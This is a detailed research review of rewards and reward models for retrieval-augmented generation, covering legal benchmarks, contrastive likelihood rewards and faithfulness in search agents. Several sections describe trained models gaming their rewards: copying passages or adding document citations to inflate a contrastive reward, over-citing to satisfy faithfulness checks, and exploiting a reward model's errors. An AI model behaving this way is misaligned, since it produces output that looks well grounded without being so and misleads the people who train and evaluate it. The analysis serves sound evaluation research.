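Training methods that tie the reward to the question have the same gap. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt's intent from the response, and use the reconstruction error to regularise the reward model. The decoder picked shorter and less sycophantic responses with 87.7% accuracy. But a decoder can infer the visitor's question equally well from "Until 8 p.m." and "Until 9 p.m.", so matching a response to the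 question can't show which answer the passage supports.

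## LegalRewardBench: legal questions with and without their evidence

Deleting or swapping part of the input often gives a scorer text unlike anything it was trained on. Franzone and colleagues avoided this in LegalRewardBench (released September 2026) by keeping each question fixed and changing only whether the retrieved passages include its evidence. The original pairs come close to a crossed test, but the team later rewrote many of them to balance response lengths, and the main results use the rewritten version.

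Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same name, *LegalRewardBench*, to an unrelated set of 1,331 human-checked pairs on Chinese legal tasks.

### One question, six contexts

The questions come from *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a set of 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question has a reference answer and a supporting passage from the Criminal Charge Book, a legal reference work that Butler and Butler split into 4,876 passages. They worded the questions as differently as possible from the passages, so that a search for shared words would often fail.

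Franzone and colleagues made six contexts for each question. Three contain the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contain ten distractors. They chose the distractors at random, with BM25 (a search formula based on shared words), or with Nomic (a model that compares meanings). To make it unlikely that a distractor contained the answer, they excluded passages from the same part of the law as the supporting passage. For example, if the supporting passage was in section 5.7.3, they didn't use anything else in 5.7 as a distractor.

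Some distractors may still contain enough evidence to answer the question. In one of Butler and Butler's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 of 100 questions correctly, although the retriever had found the supporting passage for only 52. Their judge rated 96 of the 100 answers as supported by the retrieved text, so at least 21 questions got a correct, supported answer from other passages. Many of those passages probably came from the same part of the book as the supporting passage, which LegalRewardBench excludes when choosing distractors, but some may have come from elsewhere.

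### From responses to 1,220 pairs

Four open-weight models with 14 to 744 billion parameters responded to every question with each context, producing 2,400 responses. They were told to use only the context. Without the supporting passage, the models declined to answer 95.0% of the time when the distractors were random, but only about 74% of the time when BM25 or Nomic had chosen them.

GPT-OSS-120B then labelled the responses using criteria adapted from ContextualJudgeBench. It first recorded whether a response attempted an answer. It compared each attempt with the context to judge faithfulness, and with the reference answer to judge correctness and completeness.

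A fixed rule turned these labels into preferences:

- If the context contains the supporting passage, an attempt beats a refusal. Between two attempts, faithfulness decides, then correctness, then completeness.
- If the context lacks the passage, a refusal beats an attempt, and nothing else counts.

Comparing every pair of the four responses under each context gives 3,600 comparisons. Franzone and colleagues discarded the ties and kept 1,220 pairs, which they split by question into 940 for training, 124 for development and 156 for testing.

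| What decides the pair | All pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An answer beats a refusal | 610 | 91 |
| A refusal beats an answer | 347 | 47 |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 12 |
| Correctness | 56 | 4 |
| Completeness | 38 | 2 |

In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The passage says that the court may excuse a juror who can't be impartial. The better response is that the judge may excuse the juror but doesn't have to, and the worse one is "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question." That refusal becomes the better response when the passage is removed.

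These refusal pairs are a good test of whether a scorer uses the context. The refusals are short and formulaic, so their wording gives little hint of whether they are right. A scorer that always preferred an answer would be right on 610 of the 957 refusal pairs, or 64%. Checking whether the passages match the question's topic wouldn't help much either, because most of the 347 pairs in which a refusal wins involve passages that look relevant. At most 60 of those pairs can come from random distractors, since the models attempted only about 20 answers in 400 with them.

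The benchmark is much weaker on faithfulness. Faithfulness decides only 12 of the 156 test pairs, so a scorer that missed every error like "9 p.m." where the passage has "8 p.m." would lose few points. The faithfulness labels are also the least certain. Four judge models agreed on 84.3% of them, but kappa was only 0.379, because most answers were labelled fully supported and so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The preferences across all pairs are more robust, since relabelling with the three other judges preserved 91.7% of them and reversed 1.2%. No legal expert checked the labels.

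### Why summed probabilities favour short responses

Most of the models Franzone and colleagues tested are likelihood-based, and summing log-probabilities favors short responses. In the original refusal pairs, the refusals average 11 or 12 tokens, while the answers average 94 to 104.

Suppose an 11-token refusal averages −1.0 per token with or without the supporting passage, while a 94-token answer averages −0.3 with the passage and −0.5 without it, because the passage makes the answer's wording more predictable.

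| Response | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −11.0 | −1.0 |
| Answer, passage present | −28.2 | −0.3 |
| Answer, passage absent | −47.0 | −0.5 |

The passage raises the answer's summed score by 18.8, but the refusal wins both with and without it. To beat the refusal, the answer's tokens would need a typical probability of 89% each, while the refusal's need only 37%. Averaging removes this disadvantage, but then the answer wins both times. The passage shifts the model's probabilities in the right direction, but neither score ranks the two responses correctly in both cases.

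Franzone and colleagues use sums on ContextualJudgeBench and averages on LegalRewardBench. They train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) but score responses with the tuned model's probabilities, without subtracting the original model's. Any preference the original model had for short responses therefore stays in the score until training overcomes it.

### Untuned models on ContextualJudgeBench

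The effect of length is clear in the results on 373 held-out pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. The untuned likelihood-based models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 54.3% and 62.0% overall, where chance is 50%. In question answering, they scored 78.6% to 92.0% on conciseness but only 24.0% to 40.0% on completeness. Always choosing the shorter response would produce a similar pattern.

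The models scored 66% to 78% on faithfulness in question answering. Franzone and colleagues didn't test them without the context, so it is unclear how much these scores depend on it.

Scoring by likelihood may be part of the problem. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that likelihood-based reward models rely more on superficial cues in the wording than scalar ones do. As a result, they often generalise worse, even though both kinds can be trained from the same language model on the same data.

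### Training on general and legal pairs

Franzone and colleagues next trained several models with DPO. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 280 development and test pairs of LegalRewardBench.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Legal, original | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| ContextualJudgeBench and original legal | 65.7 | 66.0 |
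| Legal, length-balanced | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| ContextualJudgeBench and length-balanced legal | 81.4 | 84.9 |

The original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy by only 2.6 points, which could be noise, since the 95% interval for a single run extends about 6 points either way. General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench helped more, although they contain no Victorian law. The large gains came only after Franzone and colleagues rewrote the legal pairs to make the two responses in each pair similar in length. They conclude that the mismatch in length had been hindering training.

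That may be true, but the test pairs had changed too. The accuracies in the table are for the length-balanced version of the benchmark, so only the models trained on rewritten pairs were tested on the kind of pair they were trained on.

### What the rewriting changed

An untuned copy of Ministral-8B did the rewriting, with a separate prompt for each kind of pair:

- Where an answer had beaten a short refusal, it replaced the refusal with a confident answer from general legal knowledge. The prompt told it to ignore the context and not to cite it.
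- Where a short refusal had beaten an answer, it replaced the refusal with one of two or three sentences, explaining what was missing.
- Where a complete answer had beaten a bare "No.", it replaced the bare answer with a brief one that was still incomplete.

This made the lengths more equal, but the design is no longer nearly crossed. In the juror example, the losing response would now be a general-knowledge answer instead of a refusal. Refusals remain only in the pairs where the passage is missing, and they are always the winning response in those pairs.

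A context-blind scorer could exploit this by picking the refusal whenever there is one, and otherwise the answer that sounds as if it is reporting a source. If those cues were perfectly reliable, it would be right on 138 of the 156 test pairs, or 88%, and guessing on the other 18 would bring it to about 94%. Ministral-8B, trained on both sets of pairs, scored 91.7% on the test pairs, up from 56.4% before training. This rule could score at least that high, though Ministral-8B may not have used it.

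The gain from training on ContextualJudgeBench pairs alone is more convincing, because that model had never seen the rewritten legal responses. But those pairs could teach a model to rate refusals higher in general, which would be enough to raise its score on a test where a refusal is never the worse response.

It is unclear whether the team also rewrote the 124 development pairs, since they list computing time for rewriting only the training and test pairs. The tuned model was right on about 77% of the development pairs, judging by its scores with and without them. If those pairs were not rewritten, that result is encouraging, because always preferring an answer to a refusal would get at most 71% of them right.

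Another experiment compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce the preferred responses without showing it the rejected ones. On the same data, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the test pairs by only 1.9 points, while DPO raised it by 35.3. The model evidently learned something from the contrast between better and worse responses. In the rewritten pairs, these responses differ in style as well as in their support from the context.

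### The missing control

Franzone and colleagues report no control that removed the context in training or testing. The 25.6-point gain therefore shows that Ministral-8B learned to recognise the preferred responses in this dataset, but not that it uses the evidence to do so.

The original data would allow a better control than deletion. One could score a short refusal and an answer written with the supporting passage, both with that passage in the context and without it. The answer should rank higher when the passage is present, and the refusal should rank higher when it is absent. The benchmark already has matched contexts for all 100 questions, so this would need no new writing.

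Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their Chinese benchmark, using reference answers instead of passages. Adding the reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%, averaged over both orders of the responses. Those judges clearly use information in the prompt, although a reference answer is easier to use than ten passages.

Some of the evidence may also have been missing from the training inputs. The default limit was 1,024 tokens, but each context has ten passages of up to 512 tokens each. Many examples probably lost part of their context, sometimes including the supporting passage, and the model couldn't learn to check an answer against a passage that had been cut.

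The results on ContextualJudgeBench give some indirect evidence of context use. After training on both sets of pairs, Ministral-8B's score rose from 74.4 to 93.0 on answerable refusals and from 30.0 to 78.0 on unanswerable ones, which raised the sum from 104.4 to 171.0. A sum so far above 100 would be strong evidence if the training pairs had come from another source, but Ministral-8B had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. The benchmark's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets and have contexts of different typical lengths, so the model could have learned to tell the two datasets apart.

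I'd guess that it learned something about recognising insufficient contexts. There is much less evidence that it learned to check claims. Its accuracy stayed at 56.8% on faithful summaries and rose from 74% to 80% on faithful answers, a gain of about three pairs.

Franzone and colleagues also read 40 of the tuned model's errors on ContextualJudgeBench. In 55% of them, the model preferred a shorter and less complete response. In another 28%, both responses were long and the model chose the unfaithful one, which was often fluent and closely followed the structure of the context. That resemblance may raise a likelihood score whether or not the context supports the response's claims.

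### Transfer to US housing law

Franzone and colleagues also tested the tuned models on American law, using two sets of questions from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025). The first, Housing Statute QA, has yes-or-no questions about each state's housing law, with excerpts from the relevant statutes, and the team used 500 of them. The scorer chooses between the answer that the statute supports and its opposite.

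Before training, Ministral-8B picked "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" and 0.3% of those whose answer was "No". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions.

Overall accuracy hid the first pattern because a scorer that always picks "Yes" is right whenever the answer is "Yes". Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of question, was 50.2%, or chance, although the reported overall accuracy was 54.2%. Balanced accuracy rose to 67.4% after training.

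However, the overall figures are inconsistent. The untuned model almost always picks "Yes", so its overall score of 54.2% implies that "Yes" is the right answer to about 54% of the questions. With that mix, the tuned model would score 66.9% overall, but its reported score is 70.4%. A mix of 140 "Yes" and 360 "No" questions fits the tuned model's figures exactly, and it also fits the untuned model's 0.3% on "No" questions, which would be one right answer in 360. But the untuned model would then have scored 28.2% overall, not 54.2%.

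The way Zheng and colleagues made the set probably also produced a surplus of "No" questions. They turned each option of a multiple-choice question into its own yes-or-no question, and most options are presumably wrong. If 360 of the 500 answers are "No", always picking "No" would score 72.0%, slightly more than the tuned model. The balanced figures are more reliable because they don't depend on the mix of "Yes" and "No" answers.

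The rise to 67.4% is real progress, because a fixed preference for either answer would score 50%, so the model must be responding to the question, the statute or both. Some questions can be answered without the statute. In the sample entry from RegLab's *HousingQA*, the public version of the set, the question is whether Alabama has a law regulating residential evictions. The answer is "Yes", but the accompanying excerpt only defines "premises".

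General legal knowledge can also help a lot. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini answered about 48% of the housing questions correctly with no passage, 71.7% with retrieved statutes, and 68.5% with a legal rule that GPT-3.5 had written without looking up the statute. These are overall accuracies, so a shift towards answering "No" might explain some of the improvement.

The set could provide a stricter test because it repeats the same questions across states. When two states have opposite answers, the question and the two responses stay the same, except for the state's name, while the statutes change. Accuracy on such pairs would be better evidence that the model used the statutes.

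The transfer was also much weaker in the other models. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 52.8% to 55.4% overall and Qwen3.5-27B from 50.8% to 53.0%, both gains within the margin of error.

### The bar exam

The second set, Bar Exam QA, has multiple-choice questions from the exam American lawyers take to qualify, each with a supporting passage. Franzone and colleagues paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one for 117 questions. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 56.4% (95% interval 47% to 65%) without the passage to 60.7% (52% to 69%) with it, a difference of five questions. Qwen3.5-9B didn't improve, and Qwen3.5-27B gained one question.

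Franzone and colleagues suggest that judging whether a text supports a claim transfers more easily than legal reasoning does. The bar-exam results are consistent with this but too imprecise to show it. The bar-exam questions are also a poor test of reading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini struggled with them even when it had the right passage, and they warn that models may have seen the publicly released questions in training.

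## CTRL-RAG and other rewards designed to depend on the context

A reward model trained on preference pairs can use the passages but doesn't have to. Another approach is to calculate the reward from the effect the passages have. In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measure how much less probable a response becomes when they remove a passage that supports it. A response that is just as probable without that passage gets no reward.

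### The contrastive likelihood reward

Each training question comes with several passages, and labels mark the ones that support the answer. The generator writes eight responses and then scores them with its own probabilities:

1. It computes the log-probability of the response given all the passages.
2. It computes the log-probability again with one supporting passage left out, repeats this for each supporting passage, and keeps the lowest result.
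3. It subtracts the second figure from the first.
4. If the difference is above a threshold, it divides by the square root of the response's length. Otherwise the reward is zero.

In symbols:

E(y) = log p(y | c, q) − minᵢ log p(y | c without dᵢ, q)

R(y) = E(y)/√T if E(y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here dᵢ is a supporting passage, T is the number of tokens in the response, and τ is the threshold. Tan and colleagues set τ to 1 because more than 95% of the responses that scored below 1 contained nothing recognisable from the supporting passages.

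The table applies the formula to the museum question with invented log-probabilities. The passage left out is the one with the Thursday hours.

| Response | Tokens | All passages | Hours passage left out | E | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until 8 p.m." | 6 | −1.2 | −7.2 | 6.0 | 2.45 |
| The café answer | 40 | −37.0 | −31.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| The refusal | 12 | −15.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 | 0 |

Fluent phrasing makes the café answer more probable both with and without the passage, so its effect largely cancels in the subtraction. In the notation used earlier, b drops out. If the generator's probabilities didn't depend on the passage, every response would score zero.

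The rewards then go into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares responses to the same question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

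A response can earn this reward by repeating a wrong passage, so Tan and colleagues also use a hybrid version. It rescales the rewards in each group to run from 0 to 1, then sets the reward to 0 for any response that doesn't contain the reference answer. The three museum responses get rewards of 1, 0 and 0, which give advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

### What CTRL-RAG achieved

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining information from several documents. Both models first learned from about 74,000 example answers. The team then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards, starting from the same point each time. The accuracy reward checks whether the response contains the reference answer, and the citation reward checks whether it cites the supporting passages.

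They measured accuracy on seven tests. The most relevant is PRGB, an earlier benchmark of theirs that uses placeholders to keep a model from answering from memory. The table gives PRGB accuracy in percent, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Reward | 8B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 30B, reasoning | 30B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 84.7 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
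| Accuracy | 86.7 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| Accuracy and citation | 86.6 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| Contrastive | 88.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| Contrastive × accuracy | 89.4 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 79.3 |

On PRGB, the contrastive reward beats the accuracy reward by more than 3 points in only one of the four settings and ties with it in another, although the paper reports a margin of more than 3 points in every comparison. The hybrid reward is more consistent. It beats the combined accuracy and citation reward by 1.0 to 2.8 points on PRGB and by 0.7 to 1.9 points on average across all seven tests.

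Some of the averages depend heavily on one test. For the 8B model without reasoning, the contrastive reward leads the accuracy reward by 2.7 points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from a biomedical test, where the contrastive reward scores 75.6% and the accuracy reward scores 58.2%. On the other six tests, the two rewards are within 0.6 points of each other.

Tan and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without documents. Their final model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an ordinary release of the same model, scored 72.0% and 29.1%. The larger gap shows that the trained model gets more out of the documents. But any training that improved answers from documents would widen this gap, and the team doesn't report the same figures for the model trained on accuracy alone.

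In the ablations, which used the 30B model without reasoning, length correction had the clearest effect. Without it, the model soon wrote repetitive responses that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by T held back learning, while dividing by √T let responses grow and then level off. Other choices mattered less. Averaging over the left-out passages instead of taking the minimum changed overall accuracy by 0.1 points, and the threshold added 0.5. Multiplying by accuracy gave 83.1% overall, against 82.9% for adding it, but adding it was better on PRGB, at 80.0% against 79.3%.

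### When the generator already knows the answer

Suppose the question is "What is the highest mountain in Great Britain?" The answer "Ben Nevis" might have a log-probability of −0.3 with the supporting passage and −0.9 without it. The difference of 0.6 is below the threshold, so a correct and supported answer gets no reward. If all eight responses get no reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Tan and colleagues kept only training questions on which the log-probabilities varied widely, which probably removed many such cases.

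A response could still earn a reward by adding "according to document 2", because the document number is hard to predict without the document. In the example Tan and colleagues give, document numbers are among the tokens with the highest rewards.

A contrastive reward also doesn't necessarily train a model to follow a passage that contradicts what it has memorised. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways, one of which added a reward for the difference between the answer's log-probability with and without the context. They tested the model on contexts that contradicted 1,089 facts it had memorised. Among responses that gave either the context's answer or the memorised one, the share following the context was 55.8% before training and 57.7% after training with this reward. The gain came from a single run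 and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Direct Preference Optimization, applied to preference pairs built around conflicts between the context and the model's knowledge, raised the share to 64.6%. On new questions of the kind used in those pairs, the share rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. The model trained with the contrastive reward had seen ordinary questions, where such conflicts are rare, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward itself caused the weaker result. But training on conflicts wasn't enough by itself, since GRPO on such data, with a reward for giving the context's answer, gained only 0.8 points.

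Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, deal with known answers directly. They train search agents, which are language models that decide for themselves when to call a search engine. Two small classifiers read the agent's hidden state. One estimates b, the probability that the agent could answer correctly without searching. The other estimates d, the probability that its answer would change if the retrieved text were deleted. A correct answer then earns:

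- 1 + λ·d·(1 − b) after a search, minus a small cost for searching more than once
- 1 + α·b without a search

Because the constants λ and α are positive, the agent gets less credit for relying on evidence as it becomes able to answer alone, and it gets a bonus for not searching when it doesn't need to. Removing the (1 − b) factor lowered a 3B agent's accuracy on one multi-hop test from 36.8% to 34.7% and raised its searches per question from 2.8 to 3.1.

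The classifiers went out of date as the agent changed. By training step 150, the original classifier for d had an AUC of only 0.589 for the 3B agent, where 0.5 is chance. Cheng and colleagues deleted the retrieved text again every 25 steps, recorded which answers changed, and refitted the classifiers, which kept the AUC at 0.878. Any fixed reward model could have the same problem, because a generator in training gradually stops writing the kind of responses the reward model learned from.

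On 600 shared questions, people judged 36.0% of this agent's answers both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% for an agent rewarded by a GPT-5 judge that checked the evidence. The new reward did about as well as a strong judge, without the cost of calling one during training.

### Copying the passages

Quoting a passage is an easy way to write text that depends on it. A fourth museum response might copy the whole hours passage in 36 tokens, with a log-probability of −9 with the passage present and −69 without it. Its E would be 60 and its reward would be 10, four times the reward for "Until 8 p.m."

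Both responses contain the correct time, so the accuracy check scores them the same. After rescaling, the quotation gets 1 and the short answer 0.24, below the group's mean of 0.31. Training would therefore make the short correct answer slightly less probable. Dividing by √T doesn't prevent this, because if each quoted token adds the same amount e to E, the reward is e√T, which still grows with the length of the quotation.

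Tan and colleagues don't report how much their models copy. They found that responses became steadily less probable without the key passage during training, and they conclude that the model was relying less on its own knowledge and more on the documents. More quoting would produce the same trend. Some quoting may be harmless, especially in the reasoning before an answer.

Copying did become a serious problem with a simpler reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward on questions that need long answers.

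| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Contains correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with GRPO raised the reward close to its maximum while the answers got worse. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, kept the amount of copying steady but more than doubled refusals. Penalising copying led the model to decline most questions. The checker behind this reward compares every sentence in the answer with the passages, so using the context isn't enough to make a reward safe to train against.

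Pham and colleagues' solution gives credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and the checker wouldn't accept it given only the question. The last condition excludes empty statements such as "The song was released." The method then compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question, so a good sentence no longer gets less credit because it appears in a bad answer.

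Among sentences the models wrote themselves, the median share that was unsupported fell by 38% across twenty combinations of model and test set, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the whole answers about as good as those of the original models. That is a modest result, but the same judges preferred none of the other trained models to the original. However, the rule would give no credit for a short quotation of the museum's hours, which is a good answer to that question.

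*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning, warns that an agent can also game a faithfulness reward by retrieving a lot of material and citing many items for each claim, so that at least one happens to support it. The paper therefore limits how much the agent may retrieve.

### False passages and missing ones

If the passage on the museum's hours wrongly gives 9 p.m. as the closing time, the contrastive reward favours "Until 9 p.m." The correct answer gets no reward because the passage makes it less probable. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

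The accuracy check prevents the wrong answer from earning a reward, but it doesn't help the correct one, because zero multiplied by one is still zero. The model then learns nothing from such a question. The check also needs a trusted reference answer, which a developer may not have for obscure facts.

The formula can't reward a correct refusal either, because it needs at least one supporting passage to leave out. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) covers this case by training on each question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with a context that doesn't. When the context contains the answer, the model gets the highest reward for answering correctly and the lowest for refusing. When it doesn't, the model gets a reward for refusing and a penalty for answering.

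In that scheme, a wrong answer still scores higher than a refusal when the context is sufficient. A generator that misread the museum's hours would score higher by answering "9 p.m." than by refusing. This discourages needless refusals, but it could also encourage guessing when the model can't tell whether its context is sufficient.

### RAG-Reward: training against a learned reward model

*RAG-Reward* trains its reward model on preference pairs that OpenAI's o3-mini labelled. The prompts come from three sources: web questions with retrieved references, restaurant records to turn into descriptions, and BBC articles to summarise. Two models drawn at random from a pool of twelve responded to each prompt. o3-mini compared the responses on four criteria, though it applied attribution only to the web questions. It was told to give hallucination and comprehensiveness more weight when choosing the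 winner.

People agreed with o3-mini's choice on 81% of 300 pairs. The paper also reports that o3-mini made the same choice 97.3% of the time when prompted to judge again, but the second prompt included the original choice, so this is weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

A scalar reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on these pairs was right on 84.3% of the test pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model. The team then used the new model to train two generators, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each generator wrote 16 responses per prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the generator learned to reproduce it.

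After one round, the reward model preferred the trained Mistral's responses to the original's in 69.2% of cases, and o3-mini preferred them in 68.4%. For Llama, the figures were 67.2% and 65.6%. These judgements are closely related to the training signal, so the human check is more convincing. People preferred the trained Mistral's responses in 66% of 150 cases (95% interval roughly 58% to 74%).

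The generator therefore improved by human standards as well, though perhaps not in faithfulness. The win rates combine all the criteria, so the gain could come from more complete or better organised responses. The improvement is also least certain on the web questions, which are closest to ordinary RAG, where people preferred the trained model in 31 of 50 cases. The experiment compared the trained model only with the original, so it can't show whether training with a general reward model would have worked as well.

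### Search agents trained on correct answers

Many search agents learn from a reward that checks only the final answer, not the retrieved text. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, October 2025) examined whether such agents properly used the retrieved text in their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each retrieved text and the reasoning that followed it, and marked the reasoning unfaithful if it ignored or contradicted the text or added unsupported claims. The table gives results in percent for four agents with 7 billion parameters each.

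| Agent | NQ, correct | NQ, faithful | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 43.3 | 56.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 48.8 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 23.6 |
| ReSearch | 39.6 | 70.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 |
| DeSA | 46.8 | 25.5 | 42.4 | 16.0 |

Correctness is a poor indicator of faithfulness here. The two versions of Search-R1 are about equally accurate, but the one trained with an extra reward for correct formatting is far less faithful. It often goes straight to its next search without discussing what it has just retrieved.

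An agent's answer can evidently depend on a document even when its reasoning doesn't faithfully explain how. Cheng and colleagues tested this dependence more directly by replacing the fact that contained the answer. They trained their 7B version of Search-R1 on correctness plus a bonus for answering without a search. Among questions it had answered correctly after searching, it kept its original answer in only 4.6% of cases once the fact was replaced.

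Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 with a small additional reward for faithful reasoning, which came from a 14B reward model trained to imitate Claude's labels. Average faithfulness over seven test sets rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three repeat runs gave accuracies between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the accuracy gain is small but probably real.

The faithfulness gain is harder to trust because the reward model used in training was also used to measure it. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples, but the trained agent may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it is measured against reference answers.

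The accuracy gain also depended on introducing the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the data. When Zhou and colleagues used it from the start, faithfulness reached 76.6% and accuracy was 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, because accuracy was no lower than with the original training.

Other results suggest that rewarding correctness alone can weaken a model's use of context. In *GRACE* (2026), this reward improved a 1.7B model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both the answers and the faithfulness. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that training on outcomes alone made models worse at finding a fact planted in a long text. Adding an objective for using the context made them better at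 this than they were before training.

### Training against a context-blind reward model

No one appears to have published the most direct comparison. It would train the same generator once with a reward model that receives the retrieved context and once with a reward model that doesn't, then measure how faithful each version's answers are.

The closest experiment comes from *Behavioral Canaries*, a data privacy study in which Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) wanted to detect whether a company had used customers' documents in training. They planted a marker in some documents and rewarded responses that reacted to it with an odd string of characters. For each of two datasets, they trained 50 generators with the documents and 50 without them.

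The reward models given the documents preferred the odd string when the marker was present, by 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on the other. The reward models without documents showed almost no such preference. In the trained generators, the marker raised the string's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12. Chen and colleagues conclude that 17% to 23% of the preference reached the generator, but reward scores and log-probabilities are on different scales, so that percentage has no clear meaning. The results still show that a generator can learn a preference that depends on the documents, though the effect can be weak.

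This experiment doesn't settle the question for RAG. The generators trained without documents also had no documents in their own prompts, so any difference could come from the generator's input or from the reward model. The study also measured the use of an odd string and didn't compare the faithfulness of the two groups' answers.

CTRL-RAG's comparison with the accuracy reward is cleaner in one way, because both generators had the documents and started from the same model. The accuracy reward is context-blind, but it checks answers against the correct one, so the café answer would earn no reward. A context-blind reward model has no correct answer to check against and might score the café answer highest. The difference between the two rewards in CTRL-RAG therefore probably understates the harm such a model could do.

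The extra training run suggested earlier for RAGferee would allow a proper test, because it would give two scalar reward models that differ only in whether they read the passages. A developer could use each model to train a copy of the same generator, with the passages in the generator's prompt, and then count each copy's unsupported statements and wrong refusals using a checker that played no part in the training. Comparing the counts would show how much the reward model's use of context matters to the finished system.
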